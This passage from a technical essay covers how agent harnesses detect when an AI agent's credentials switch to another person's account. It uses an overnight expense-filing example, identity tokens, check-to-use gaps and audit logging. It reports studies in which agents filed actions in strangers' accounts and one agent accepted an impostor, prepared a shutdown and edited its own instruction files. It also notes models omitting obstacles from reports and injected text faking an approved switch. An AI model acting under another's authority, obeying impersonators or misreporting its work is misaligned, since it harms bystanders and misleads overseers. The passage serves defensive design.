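The record also has to be stored apart from the credentials. If the colleague logs in on the shared machine, the program may overwrite Alice's tokens and account name with the colleague's. A check against the stored name would then find a match, and the agent would miss the switch.

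The harness isn't notified of some credential events, such as another process overwriting the token file. To catch these, it can store a hash of the last token it checked and compare it with a hash of the token it is about to send. If the hashes differ, the harness repeats the check. An agent that goes through eight hourly tokens then needs about eight checks, however many claims it files.

The agent field is the hardest to confirm because the "act" field is inside an access token that the harness isn't supposed to read. The harness can at least record which actor credential it sent with each token exchange.

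### Where the answer comes from

| Source | What the harness does | What it learns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID token | Reads the one that arrives with a login or refresh reply | Issuer, subject and client | The server may leave it out of a refresh reply |
| UserInfo | Sends the access token to the login system's UserInfo address | Subject, sometimes name and email | May reject a token meant only for the expenses service |
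| The service's "who am I" call | Sends the access token to the expenses service | The account as the service sees it, sometimes the organisation | No standard form, and some services have none |

An ID token is the most convenient source of the principal's identity because it needs no extra request. If it is missing, the harness can query UserInfo. This also works when Alice isn't logged in if the harness has a refresh token obtained through the "offline_access" scope, which the OpenID Foundation defines for this purpose. But the foundation's sample UserInfo reply includes a subject, a name and an email address, and no issuer. Only a signed reply has to name the issuer. If the reply is unsigned, the harness has to infer the issuer from the server it contacted, after verifying that server's certificate.

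When one login opens several accounts at a service, a "who am I" call is the best evidence of which account the agent is using. The 2025 MCP discussion gives the example of a travel service with work and personal profiles.

A harness's own status display is weaker evidence because it may show stored details. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's status command can show the organisation and email address saved for a login that has already expired. Those details help a person log in again, but they don't confirm who the next credential belongs to.

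OpenID Connect can also prevent some mismatches in the browser. When the harness needs a new authorization, such as the step-up for the manager's cost code, it can request a particular subject. If the person signed in has a different subject, the login must fail. This would stop a step-up from attaching to Alice's personal account unnoticed. But support for such requests is optional, so the harness still has to compare the subject it gets back with the one it requested.

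### Why the access token is the wrong place to look

*JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021) forbids clients to decode access tokens, although many are JWTs with a readable "sub" field and decoding one would save a request. The authorization server and the service may change the format at any time, for example to opaque strings, and a client that depends on reading the token would then stop working.

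The subject in an access token can also change while the user stays the same. Bertocci says the authorization server should give a user a different subject at each service to keep services from tracking the user. To keep even a single service from linking a user's requests, the server should put a different subject in every token. Alice's token could then have the subject "a7f3" at 23:00 and "c19e" at midnight, and a harness that compared the two would wrongly stop her run.

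Reading a token can still help a person investigate an incident, as with the user ID in Erik's Twitter token. But a check that depends on finding the ID there would work only as long as Twitter kept that format.

### Identifiers that change, differ or cover too little

The OpenID Foundation states that only the issuer and subject together identify a user reliably, so an agent can compare both to notice a change of principal. An issuer must never give one user's subject to another, but it may reassign an email address. Clients therefore must not use an email address as a unique identifier, although it is the most obvious thing to compare. The same rule applies to phone numbers, preferred usernames and names.

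Checking an email address can produce both kinds of error. If Alice changes her surname and her email address changes too, the check rejects her own credential. If she leaves and her employer gives "alice@" to a new employee called Alice, the check accepts the new employee's credential for the first Alice's task.

Subjects have a trap of their own. Some issuers use pairwise identifiers, which give the same person a different subject at different clients so that those clients can't compare notes. One of the OpenID Foundation's example methods is

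sub = SHA-256(sector identifier || local account ID || salt),

where || means joining the values and the salt is a secret that the issuer keeps. The sector identifier stands for a client or a group of related clients. By default it is the host name of the address to which the browser returns after login.

The expense agent and a receipt reader from another vendor can get different subjects for Alice from the same issuer, and comparing them would then raise a false alarm. Even within one product, every user's subject changes if the vendor moves the return address to a new domain, unless the vendor has registered a list of addresses that the issuer treats as one sector. The harness should therefore store the client identifier with each subject and never copy an expected subject from one program to another.

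The issuer and subject can also both match when the principal has changed. Suppose Alice also does the accounts for a subsidiary, and both companies use the same login system. She is user 1042 for both and picks the company from a menu after logging in. If the agent's new token opens the subsidiary's account, the agent files her claims under the subsidiary's authority. The fields that a client can request with OpenID Connect's standard scopes don't include an organisation, so the harness has to get that from the service. Comparing only the organisation would miss a switch from Alice to a colleague at the same company.

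### The check added after the wrong tweet

The agent that had tweeted from its creator's account got a check of this kind within half an hour of the discovery. According to Bob, the program lowercases the username that Twitter returns after a login and exits if it doesn't match the expected one. The check runs after saved-token, interactive and fallback logins, and in a script that runs before each half-hourly cycle. It needs no extra request because the program already fetched the username from Twitter.

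This check would have stopped the program when it loaded Erik's credential. But it compares handles, so it has the same weaknesses as comparing email addresses. If someone renames @TimeToBuildBob, the program will shut down even though the account is the same. If another user later takes the old name, the check would accept that user's account. This is unlikely to do harm here, because the program would also need a credential for that account. Pairwise subjects and shared company logins are not relevant to this check.

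Comparing handles is a reasonable safeguard for one public account, although comparing numeric user IDs would be better. The same check would be riskier in a company where hundreds of people share a login system and administrators reassign addresses.

Where the expected name is stored and where the check runs matter more than the choice of identifier. The program reads the expected name from an environment variable, and its tokens also came from an environment file. If both are in that file, someone who replaces it with Erik's changes the credential and the expected name together, so the check still passes. Each login path also has to call the check separately, so a developer who adds a new path can forget it. Checking in the function that posts tweets would cover every path. *Account Identity Drift in Agent Operations* (2026), a short draft note on running agents, recommends roughly this,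 with one required identity call before any post. Its check also compares handles.

### What it costs to check seldom

Hashing the token before each request works only if the harness holds the token. A browser agent relies on the site's cookies, and a command-line tool such as gh looks up its own active account. In these cases the harness has to check periodically which account is active, and the effect of checking infrequently is easy to calculate.

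Let n be the number of actions between two checks, and assume that a switch is equally likely to happen just before any of them. If it happens before action k, actions k to n use the wrong authority, which is n − k + 1 actions. The average over all values of k is

(n + (n − 1) + … + 1) / n = (n + 1) / 2.

For a night with 40 claims, this gives:

| Claims between checks (n) | Checks needed | Wrong claims after a switch, on average | Worst case |
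|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 20.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

If an identity call takes a fraction of a second, even 40 of them add little time to an eight-hour run. Infrequent checks make sense only if the service limits the number of calls or the agent's actions are easy to undo.

The assumption of equal likelihood is crude because switches cluster around credential events. Checking right after each event therefore catches more switches than the same number of evenly spaced checks. The formula also assumes that the wrong account is still active at the next check. If a person switches gh to a personal account and back within ten minutes, a check every half hour may miss both switches.

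### The gap between check and use

In the table's last row, the harness checks before every claim, but one claim still goes out under the wrong authority because the switch can happen between the check and the request. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

A harness can easily create such a gap by accident. It reads Alice's token from the store, confirms that it is hers, and then calls a general "send request" function, which reads the store again. If another process has replaced the token in the meantime, the harness has checked one token and sent another. The remedy is to read the store once:

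```
token = read_store()
who = ask_identity(token)
if who does not match expected_identity: stop
send(request, token)
```

The last line sends the same token that the harness checked. A bearer token normally belongs to one account for as long as it is valid, so a later change in the store doesn't affect the request. With gh, the harness can do the same by extracting a token, checking it and setting GH_TOKEN to it for the one command. A browser has no equivalent, so the best the agent can do is check the account shown on the page where it submits the form.

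Sending the same token doesn't help when the change happens at the server, as when Alice's employer withdraws her right to file claims. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with an agent that changed tickets under an approval held by a separate service. The client's final recheck stopped all 15 writes when the approval was gone before the recheck, but none of the 15 when it disappeared just after. The writes stopped in both cases only when the approval service issued a single-use reservation and the ticket service consumed it in the same operation as the write.

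The two kinds of change therefore need checks in different places. The harness can check whose token it is sending, but only the service can ensure that the authority still exists when the write happens.

### Whether models notice

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model notices an account swap mid-task, though none of the 2026 experiments described here tests this directly. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and gave agents a memory of stored passwords. Each task began with the requester's name. In the main test, the researchers replaced the requester's password for one app with another user's working username and password, and ran seven models on 35 tasks each.

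When the stored record didn't name its owner, each model acted in the other person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. The other person's data changed in 4 to 15 runs per model. The username was usually a clue, but the models rarely followed it up. In a related set of tasks, DeepSeek Flash looked at the account's profile after logging in as the wrong user in 12 of 98 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 5 of 116.

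What the memory contained made a large difference:

- With the requester's own password also in memory, DeepSeek's wrong-account runs fell from 31 of 35 to 1, and Sonnet's from 31 to none.
- With the owner's name written into each note, such runs fell from 92 to 1 across 305 matched pairs.
- An added instruction to use only the requester's credentials helped less. It cut the runs from 31 to 13 for DeepSeek, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4, and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.
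- If every note wrongly named the requester as the owner, much of the misuse came back. In one format, DeepSeek used the other person's password in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 30.

So and colleagues designed the main test as a high-risk case, not as an estimate of how often this happens. When they let agents search a realistic shared memory, DeepSeek used another user's account in at most 3 of 60 runs, although other people's passwords appeared for most of the apps it needed. But the high-risk case resembles a fallback at 02:00, when Alice's own credential has failed and only the colleague's is left. Alice's model would have even less information, since it never sees a username or password. The agents in AppWorld also couldn't ask the user, though a real agent might be able to.

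Task scores are a poor way to detect when an agent is using the wrong account. Twenty-nine runs passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's login. In one, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine tests.

Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals and altered facts in the middle of a task, but did not swap accounts. Each model faced 36 changes under each of three conditions: no signal, a notice that arrived with a tool's reply, and a status tool it could call at any time. The table shows how often the model completed the task with an unauthorized change.

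| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the runs. Without a signal, the model often had no way to discover the change, so those results make the models look worse than they are. But even among the 14 changes that a model could have discovered with its ordinary tools, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9.

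A notice in a tool's reply reaches the model without being asked for, but a harness that only offers a "who am I" tool relies on the model to call it. In the study, notices of withdrawn approvals and altered facts almost eliminated unauthorized changes for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models. A status tool worked nearly as well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. It helped the Claude models much less, and Sonnet called it in only 12 runs. A notice of a changed account would probably help too, but the study didn't test one.

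### Whether models accept a claimed identity

A model may also accept a display name as proof of identity. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person on the chat service Discord changed their display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner. In a channel where the agent already knew the owner, it checked the person's permanent Discord user ID and refused. When the same person opened a new private channel under that name, the agent accepted them as the owner and began preparing a system shutdown. It also changed its own stored instruction files at the impostor's request. This single case can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a model can make the right check in one conversation and omit it in the next.

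The software often gives the model nothing better than a name to identify the user. *SudoBench* (2026) examined the code of four agent runtimes and found that none showed the model a stable identifier for the person making a request. SecLawAI passed on a chat number and a first name that the user could change. IronClaw kept a stable user ID internally, for uses such as separating customers' data, but left it out of the model's prompt.

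*ResidualAuth* (2026) tested a related case, in which several authenticated users call one agent. It compared a shared context with separate contexts for each user, and measured whether forbidden information reached the model and whether permission changes reached the right user's context. The results varied by model, and there were only 12 pairs of episodes per model for each question. The experiment did not measure whether a model notices that the user has changed.

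Research on the subject is thin. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers up to July and found only two on identity and credential delegation and two on time-of-check to time-of-use errors. Both identity papers propose mechanisms instead of measuring failures. Rashidi names authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever" as a root cause of problems with permissions, files and tools, but doesn't list it for the identity papers. Rechecking whose credential an agent holds seems to fall between identity and time-of-check research. The experiment by So and colleagues appeared three months after the survey.

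### Harness, gateway or model

The harness is the natural place for the check because it has access to most credential events, has a record of which task is running, and can compare identifiers exactly. But it controls only the requests it sends. If the model has a command line, it can run gh or another program directly, and that program will select its own credential.

A gateway that holds the credentials and sends every outside request closes this gap, because it sends the same credential it checked, as long as the agent has no other route to the service. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a design in which a custodian keeps the credentials, checks that the user has approved a precisely described operation, and carries out that operation itself. But the gateway relies on the harness to identify whom each task is for, and if it serves many people, it can mix them up just as a shared MCP server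 can.

The model is the worst place to put the only check for a changed principal, because it normally sees no token and may not be running when the change happens. Santos-Grueiro found this problem in LangChain, a framework for building agents. Its approval feature pauses a tool call until a person decides, then later executes the call without rechecking. In 23 runs, the ticket or its approval changed during the pause, and all 28 pending writes went through without authority. A check outside the model blocked all 28 in matching runs.

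A check in the harness is enough for a small setup with one harness and no command line. A company that runs many agents has good reason to add a gateway. In both cases, the software should put the confirmed identity into the model's context so that the model can detect mismatches that an exact comparison would miss, such as an unfamiliar name on a list of receipts.

### The check on Alice's night

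| Time | Event | What the harness finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Alice logs in and confirms the account | Employer's issuer, user 1042, employer's account | Record stored |
| 23:00 | Refresh with an ID token | Same issuer and subject; the service confirms the organisation | Match |
| 00:20 | Step-up through a browser signed in to her personal account | Login fails, or returns another subject | Mismatch |
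| 01:00 | Refresh without an ID token | The service's "who am I" call returns Alice and her employer | Match |
| 02:00 | Fallback to the colleague's credential | The call returns the colleague | Mismatch before the first claim |

If the service had no "who am I" call and UserInfo rejected the token, the result at 01:00 would be unknown. The refresh token would still be good evidence that the principal had not changed, provided the harness knew it came from Alice's login. At 02:00 the harness would have no such evidence for the colleague's credential.

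The check doesn't detect a loss of authority, such as the employer's withdrawal at 03:10 of Alice's right to file claims, because the subject stays the same.

A "who am I" check can also miss faults inside a server. An MCP server might use a cached connection that belongs to the colleague, as HashiCorp's Terraform server could, even though Alice's harness checked and sent the right token. If the server answers the call by reading the name from Alice's verified token, it returns "Alice" and then files the claim through the colleague's connection. If it instead passes the call through that same connection, it returns the colleague's name, and the harness catches the fault. The check also can't detect a reply that the server sends to the wrong client, or a translation table that maps user 1042 to the colleague's account but leaves the "who am I" answer correct.

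For some of these faults, the harness can check the result as well as the credential. After the first claim, it can read the claim back and compare the owner the service recorded with the expected identity. If they differ, the harness can stop before sending the other 39 claims, though the first has already gone out under the wrong authority.

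## What the agent should do and say when its principal changes

The right response depends on what has changed and whether anyone asked for the change. When the check at 02:00 shows that the harness holds the colleague's credential, the agent should stop before it files another claim. It should keep working after the ordinary refresh at 23:00, because stopping then would needlessly lose Alice a night's work.

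### A response for each kind of change

The table covers the five kinds of change from Alice's night. An account switch has two rows because the agent's response depends on whether Alice asked for the switch.

| What changed | Example | What the agent does | Whom the harness tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the token | Refresh at 23:00 | Continues | The log |
| Permissions | No access to a manager's cost code at 00:20 | Files the claims it can and sets the others aside | Alice, in the morning report |
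| Account, unrequested | Fallback to the colleague's credential at 02:00 | Stops before the next action | Alice at once; the colleague and the service if the agent did anything there |
| Account, at Alice's request | She moves the task to another of her accounts | Names both accounts, waits for a yes and continues | Alice |
| Acting agent | The receipt reader takes over part of the job | Continues if Alice's grant covers the handover | The log; Alice too if an outside company runs the new agent |
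| End of authority | The employer withdraws her right to file at 03:10 | Stops and tries no other credential | Alice and her employer |

Alice couldn't act on a message about each refresh. A missing permission matters to her only if it delays a claim, and the agent can wait until the morning report to tell her about that. Extra permissions need more care. If a new token also lets the agent approve claims, the agent shouldn't use that permission until she agrees, because she asked it only to file them.

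The case for stopping after an unrequested switch rests on costs. Let p be the probability that the new account is wrong for the task, W the cost of undoing what the agent does there, and D the cost of a needless wait. Continuing costs p × W on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) × D, so stopping is cheaper when

p > D / (D + W).

If a needless wait wastes 10 minutes of Alice's time and undoing wrong claims takes everyone involved 90 minutes, the agent should stop whenever p exceeds 10%. When the subject differs and nobody asked for a switch, p is far above 10%.

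When a crude check raises many false alarms, it is better to fix the comparison, for example by using issuers and subjects instead of email addresses, than to ignore the check. With 19 false alarms for every real switch, p is only 5%, and by the formula an agent would do better on average if it ignored the check. People would soon turn such a check off. But that average combines Alice's gain from continuing with the harm from a mistake, much of which falls on the colleague.

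The agent can safely continue some work that doesn't use anyone's account, such as sorting receipts it has already read or preparing claims on the laptop. Even reading the colleague's claims can do harm, because the agent will then have seen something Alice may have no right to see.

A company can also arrange a substitute account beforehand. If the finance department lets the agent file through a departmental account whenever an employee's login fails, and Alice accepts this at 22:00, the harness can store that account as a second permitted identity. The principal still changes at 02:00, but Alice and the department have already agreed to it. This suits jobs where an interruption would cause serious damage, such as keeping a production system running.

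If the identity check returns no answer after a refresh that used a token from Alice's login, the harness can continue and log the missing answer. If the check returns no answer after a fallback, the harness should stop.

### When Alice asks for the switch

Alice's request counts only if it concerns this task. If she switches GitHub's command-line program to her personal account for a hobby project, she hasn't asked the agent to move its work to that account, so the harness should treat the resulting mismatch as unrequested.

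If Alice does ask the agent to switch accounts, it needs to ask her only one question, such as "Should I file the remaining nine work claims from your personal account?" This tells her the consequence, which she may not have thought about when she made the request. After she says yes, the harness replaces the expected identity and doesn't ask again at each token refresh.

Alice can decide this only for authority that is hers to use. If she tells the agent to use the test credential on the laptop, the colleague has to agree too. She can let the agent into her personal account, but her employer decides whether work receipts may go there.

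### Approvals and queued actions

An approval lets the agent use a particular person's authority for a particular purpose. Many harnesses probably store far less detail, perhaps only a line such as "submit_claim: always allow". If Alice saved that setting at 22:00, it would also let the agent file claims from the colleague's account at 02:00.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), an IETF draft that expired in September, proposes a fuller record. The authorization server would sign a record of what it displayed to the user, what the user did and when. This record goes into an access token for one verified user, whom the token must not identify by a plain username. In the draft's example, a user asks the agent to add "something cheap" to a shopping cart. The agent restates this as adding items under 50 dollars until 23:59, and the user confirms that exact wording.

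Alice's token, whose subject is user 1042, could record an approval for hotel claims of up to 250 euros each until 06:00. The colleague's token would not contain that approval. A harness that doesn't support the draft can get part of the benefit by storing the issuer, subject and organisation with each approval and ignoring approvals that don't match the current credential.

Queued actions can run under the wrong account because harnesses often attach the token only when they send a request. Suppose a claim times out at 01:59 and the harness schedules a retry for 02:01. The retry contains Alice's receipt and amount, but it goes out with whatever token is then in the store. The harness should therefore record the intended principal with each queued action and hold the whole queue when the account changes.

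Drafts in the expenses service should stay in the account where the agent created them. If the colleague's token can't open Alice's draft, the agent may conclude that the draft is gone and recreate it, which would copy her receipts into the colleague's account. If a "not found" error comes right after a credential event, the agent should check which account it is using before it recreates the draft.

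### Memory and data the agent has already read

An agent may store Alice's usual cost centre, her manager's name and the bank account for her refunds. If it used those notes in the colleague's account, it could send the colleague's refunds to Alice. Keeping a separate memory for each principal prevents this. Anything the agent learned from the colleague's account between 02:00 and the stop also has to stay out of Alice's memory.

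Data in the model's context is harder to separate, since a receipt stays there after the model has read it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a similar mistake among its example failures, in which a data analysis agent reuses prompts and intermediate results from one tenant in another tenant's workflow. The agent does this because its context still holds material from the previous job.

The dependable remedy is to start a new context for the new principal. Any information that should carry over goes into a short handover note, which the owner of the information can read before it is passed on. If Alice moves a task from her work account to her personal account, the note might say that she prefers window seats, but it shouldn't include a client's name from a work receipt. The agent may have to repeat some questions and reading in the new context. Keeping the old context will often be reasonable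 when both accounts belong to the same person and the same organisation.

When Alice signs in again in the morning, her own unexpired approvals apply again, and the harness can release the queue. If the agent read anything in the colleague's account, it should start from a copy of the context saved before 02:00.

### Who has to be told, and who cleans up

Suppose the agent had filed 28 of Alice's 40 claims by 02:00, and the harness checks the account only periodically. The harness detects the switch at 02:10, after the agent has filed three more claims under the colleague's authority, with nine left to file.

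Alice needs to know because her work is incomplete and three of her claims are in the wrong place. The colleague needs to know because the claims carry the colleague's name, and the employer may pay the refunds into the colleague's bank account. The people who run the expenses service may have to cancel the claims, and they should disable the forgotten test credential. If the agent had only tried to log in and then stopped, it would have no claims to list for the colleague, but the people who run the service should still disable the credential.

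The colleague or an administrator should withdraw the three claims, not the agent. The agent could only do so with the colleague's credential, which would mean acting under the colleague's authority again without permission. Until the claims are withdrawn, the agent shouldn't file them again for Alice, because the employer might pay each one twice.

If Alice's authority ended because she left the company at 02:05, a notice sent to her work mailbox won't reach her. The harness therefore needs a contact at the employer from the start.

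### A sample notice and its log record

The notice to Alice can be short:

> At 02:00 the expenses agent switched from your work account to another employee's account without being asked. It filed three claims there, for €41, €212 and €68, before stopping at 02:10. Nine claims are on hold. You can resume them by signing in to your work account.

The message gives the account in use before and after the switch, the time of the switch, what the agent did in between, and what is on hold. The amounts let Alice recognise the three claims without opening her colleague's account. If the message were vaguer, such as "there was a problem with your login", she would probably sign in and let the agent continue without finding out about the claims.

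The log needs identifiers instead of descriptions. A useful model is the "authorization transition" record that Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose in another IETF draft. It contains a previous state, a new state, the event that triggered the change and the party responsible. Adapted to the switch at 02:00, with simplified values, it could look like this:

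```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-017",
  "trace_id": "alice-expenses-night",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "effective_from": "02:00",
  "detected_at": "02:10",
  "previous_state": {
    "iss": "employer-login",
    "sub": "user-1042",
    "organisation": "employer"
  },
  "new_state": {
    "iss": "employer-login",
    "sub": "user-2077",
    "organisation": "employer"
  },
  "trigger": { "type": "fallback_after_failed_refresh" },
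  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "expense-agent" },
  "requested_by": null,
  "actions_between": ["clm_29", "clm_30", "clm_31"],
  "actions_on_hold": 9,
  "notified": ["user-1042", "user-2077", "expenses-admin"]
}
```

The times, the identity fields and the last four fields are additions to the draft's example, in which the two states contain only permissions. If Alice's token and the colleague's token both allowed reading receipts and submitting claims, those two states would be identical and the record would not show the switch.

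The log should record both when the switch happened and when someone noticed it, because the agent may act wrongly in between. If the harness can't determine when the switch happened, it should use the time of the last successful check as the start and list every action since then as doubtful. The log should never contain the tokens themselves.

### What the AUDIT session would standardise

Alice's harness, the authorization server and the expenses service may each keep a log, but in different formats and with different identifiers. An IETF proposal, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), would let an investigator connect the logs. Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session on the proposal, arguing that current logs make it hard to establish who started an action, under which authority it happened and how permissions changed along the way.

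The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but the session took place at its November meeting in San Francisco (IETF 127), as Flanagan confirms. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which helps the IETF decide whether to form a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts and reserved 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter.

The draft charter from May in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Birkholz, 2026) gives the clearest view of what a working group would produce. It lists the inconsistent recording of "identity transitions" as one of the problems. The planned work covers an architecture, common data formats for audit records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment, but excludes auditing policies. A standard could therefore define how to record the switch at 02:00, but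 each company would still decide whether its agents must stop and whom they must tell.

Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the audit trail into four kinds of record:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved.
- Action records contain what happened at the service or tool.
- Delegation records contain who gave authority to whom.
- Authorization transition records contain changes such as a first grant, an extra approval, a revocation or an expiry.

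Each party keeps its own record, because an agent's account of its own actions can't settle a dispute with an outsider. A shared identifier connects the records. Separate records are especially useful after an unnoticed switch, when the harness may still log Alice's name while the expenses service logs her colleague's. An investigator who compares the two can see that they disagree from 02:00 on.

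The draft requires agents to pass on the principal's identity unchanged unless a token exchange explicitly authorizes a change, which the fallback at 02:00 doesn't do. One suggested way is an HTTP header, "Audit-On-Behalf-Of". If that header named Alice while the access token belonged to the colleague, the expenses service would have enough information to refuse the request. But Kühlewind and Birkholz leave real-time enforcement outside the draft's scope, so the service would have to add that check itself.

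The draft is also inconsistent about which field identifies the user. In its text, the user is the "sub" of any token issued for the task, but in its sample token the "sub" is the agent and the user appears in a separate delegation chain. Comparing only the "sub" fields of tokens like the sample would miss the switch, because they would name the same agent before and after it.

Logins that don't use OAuth are another gap. Sweeney (2026), commenting on the proposal, asked for guidance on delegation chains where one step relies on cookies, API keys or a service's own session tokens. Browser agents and setups with shared keys rely on these credentials, and they are among the hardest cases in which to establish which account is in use.

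### Whether the model can do the reporting

The model already writes the summary that Alice reads in the morning, so it seems the natural choice to write a notice too, but models sometimes leave problems out of such summaries. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so better conduct doesn't guarantee better reporting. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

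OpenAI's finding is about obstacles rather than account switches, and it covers only one company's models. A successful fallback is probably harder for a model to report than a missing file, because the model still gets back "claim received". Instructing the model to mention every obstacle can't help if it doesn't encounter any.

The harness should therefore write the notice from its own records and send it to Alice directly. Those records include both accounts, the time of the last successful check and the requests sent after it, so the harness can fill in a fixed template without leaving out the awkward details. If the notice reached her only through the model's summary, the model could shorten or omit it.

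The model can still add information the harness lacks, such as which claims are urgent. If it detects a mismatch that the harness missed, it needs a way to pause the run and ask for a check, even if it can't explain what happened.

The harness also has to tell the model about the change, so that the model doesn't keep planning as if it were still using the old account. The harness can attach a notice to the next tool result. With GPT-6, it can instead use what OpenAI calls mid-turn steering, which lets an application send the model further user instructions while it works. A harness that uses this channel should mark the notice as its own, so that the model doesn't mistake it for a request from Alice to switch accounts. The model shouldn't treat similar text in an email or a document as a notice from the harness, because an attacker could use such text to make a switch look approved.

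### Too many questions, unread notices and names

A harness that made Alice confirm every refresh would prompt her seven times a night after her first login, or 140 times in 20 nights. If one prompt involved the wrong account, she would have to spot it among 139 harmless ones. People who get that many prompts tend to approve them without reading, which security specialists call consent fatigue. Under the rules above, Alice gets a prompt only after a mismatch, which avoids most of this problem. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends human approval or an extra check for high-impact or irreversible actions. This would add some prompts, but for actions where Alice has something to decide.

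Notices can also go unread. The wrong username in the log of Bob's Twitter program went unread for about two days. Sending a notice therefore can't replace stopping. With the nine claims on hold, Alice will find out when she looks for them, even if she deletes the message. The harness can also show the notice on the page where she signs in again.

Telling both employees what happened can reveal their identities to each other. The sample notice says "another employee's account" because Alice can sign in and resume her claims without knowing whose it was. The colleague needs only the three claim numbers and the time, and an administrator who handles the correction can see both names. Withholding names protects Alice only partly, because her receipts are already in the colleague's account and may show where she travelled. It better protects the owner of the leftover account, who might, for instance,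 be investigating a complaint about her.

Flanagan's privacy objection also applies to the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that an identifier that connects records across services can also be used to link a user's activities there. Their suggested remedies include a different identifier for each service, encryption that only a chosen auditor can decrypt, and hashes in place of conversations and tool results. Each of these slows an investigation, because someone has to match the identifiers or retrieve the hidden content before seeing what happened.

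### When nobody is awake

Alice can't answer a question at 02:10, and the deadline is 06:00. The harness can send the notice to her phone, but it shouldn't treat her silence as consent. If she sleeps until seven, nine claims will be late. That is usually a small loss for expenses, and her employer can accept late claims more easily than it can correct claims filed under the wrong name.

The agent can stop filing claims without stopping the whole run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model in Codex can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but wait for a reply before making consequential decisions. Alice's agent could likewise check the nine remaining receipts for missing dates and prepare the forms on the laptop. It would then need only a few minutes to file them when she signs in.

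The best time to plan for an unattended failure is 22:00, while Alice is still there. The harness can ask her once whether to wait, call her, or contact a manager if her login stops working. A manager on duty can extend the deadline or approve the use of a departmental account, but can't approve the use of the colleague's account on the colleague's behalf, however urgent the claims are.
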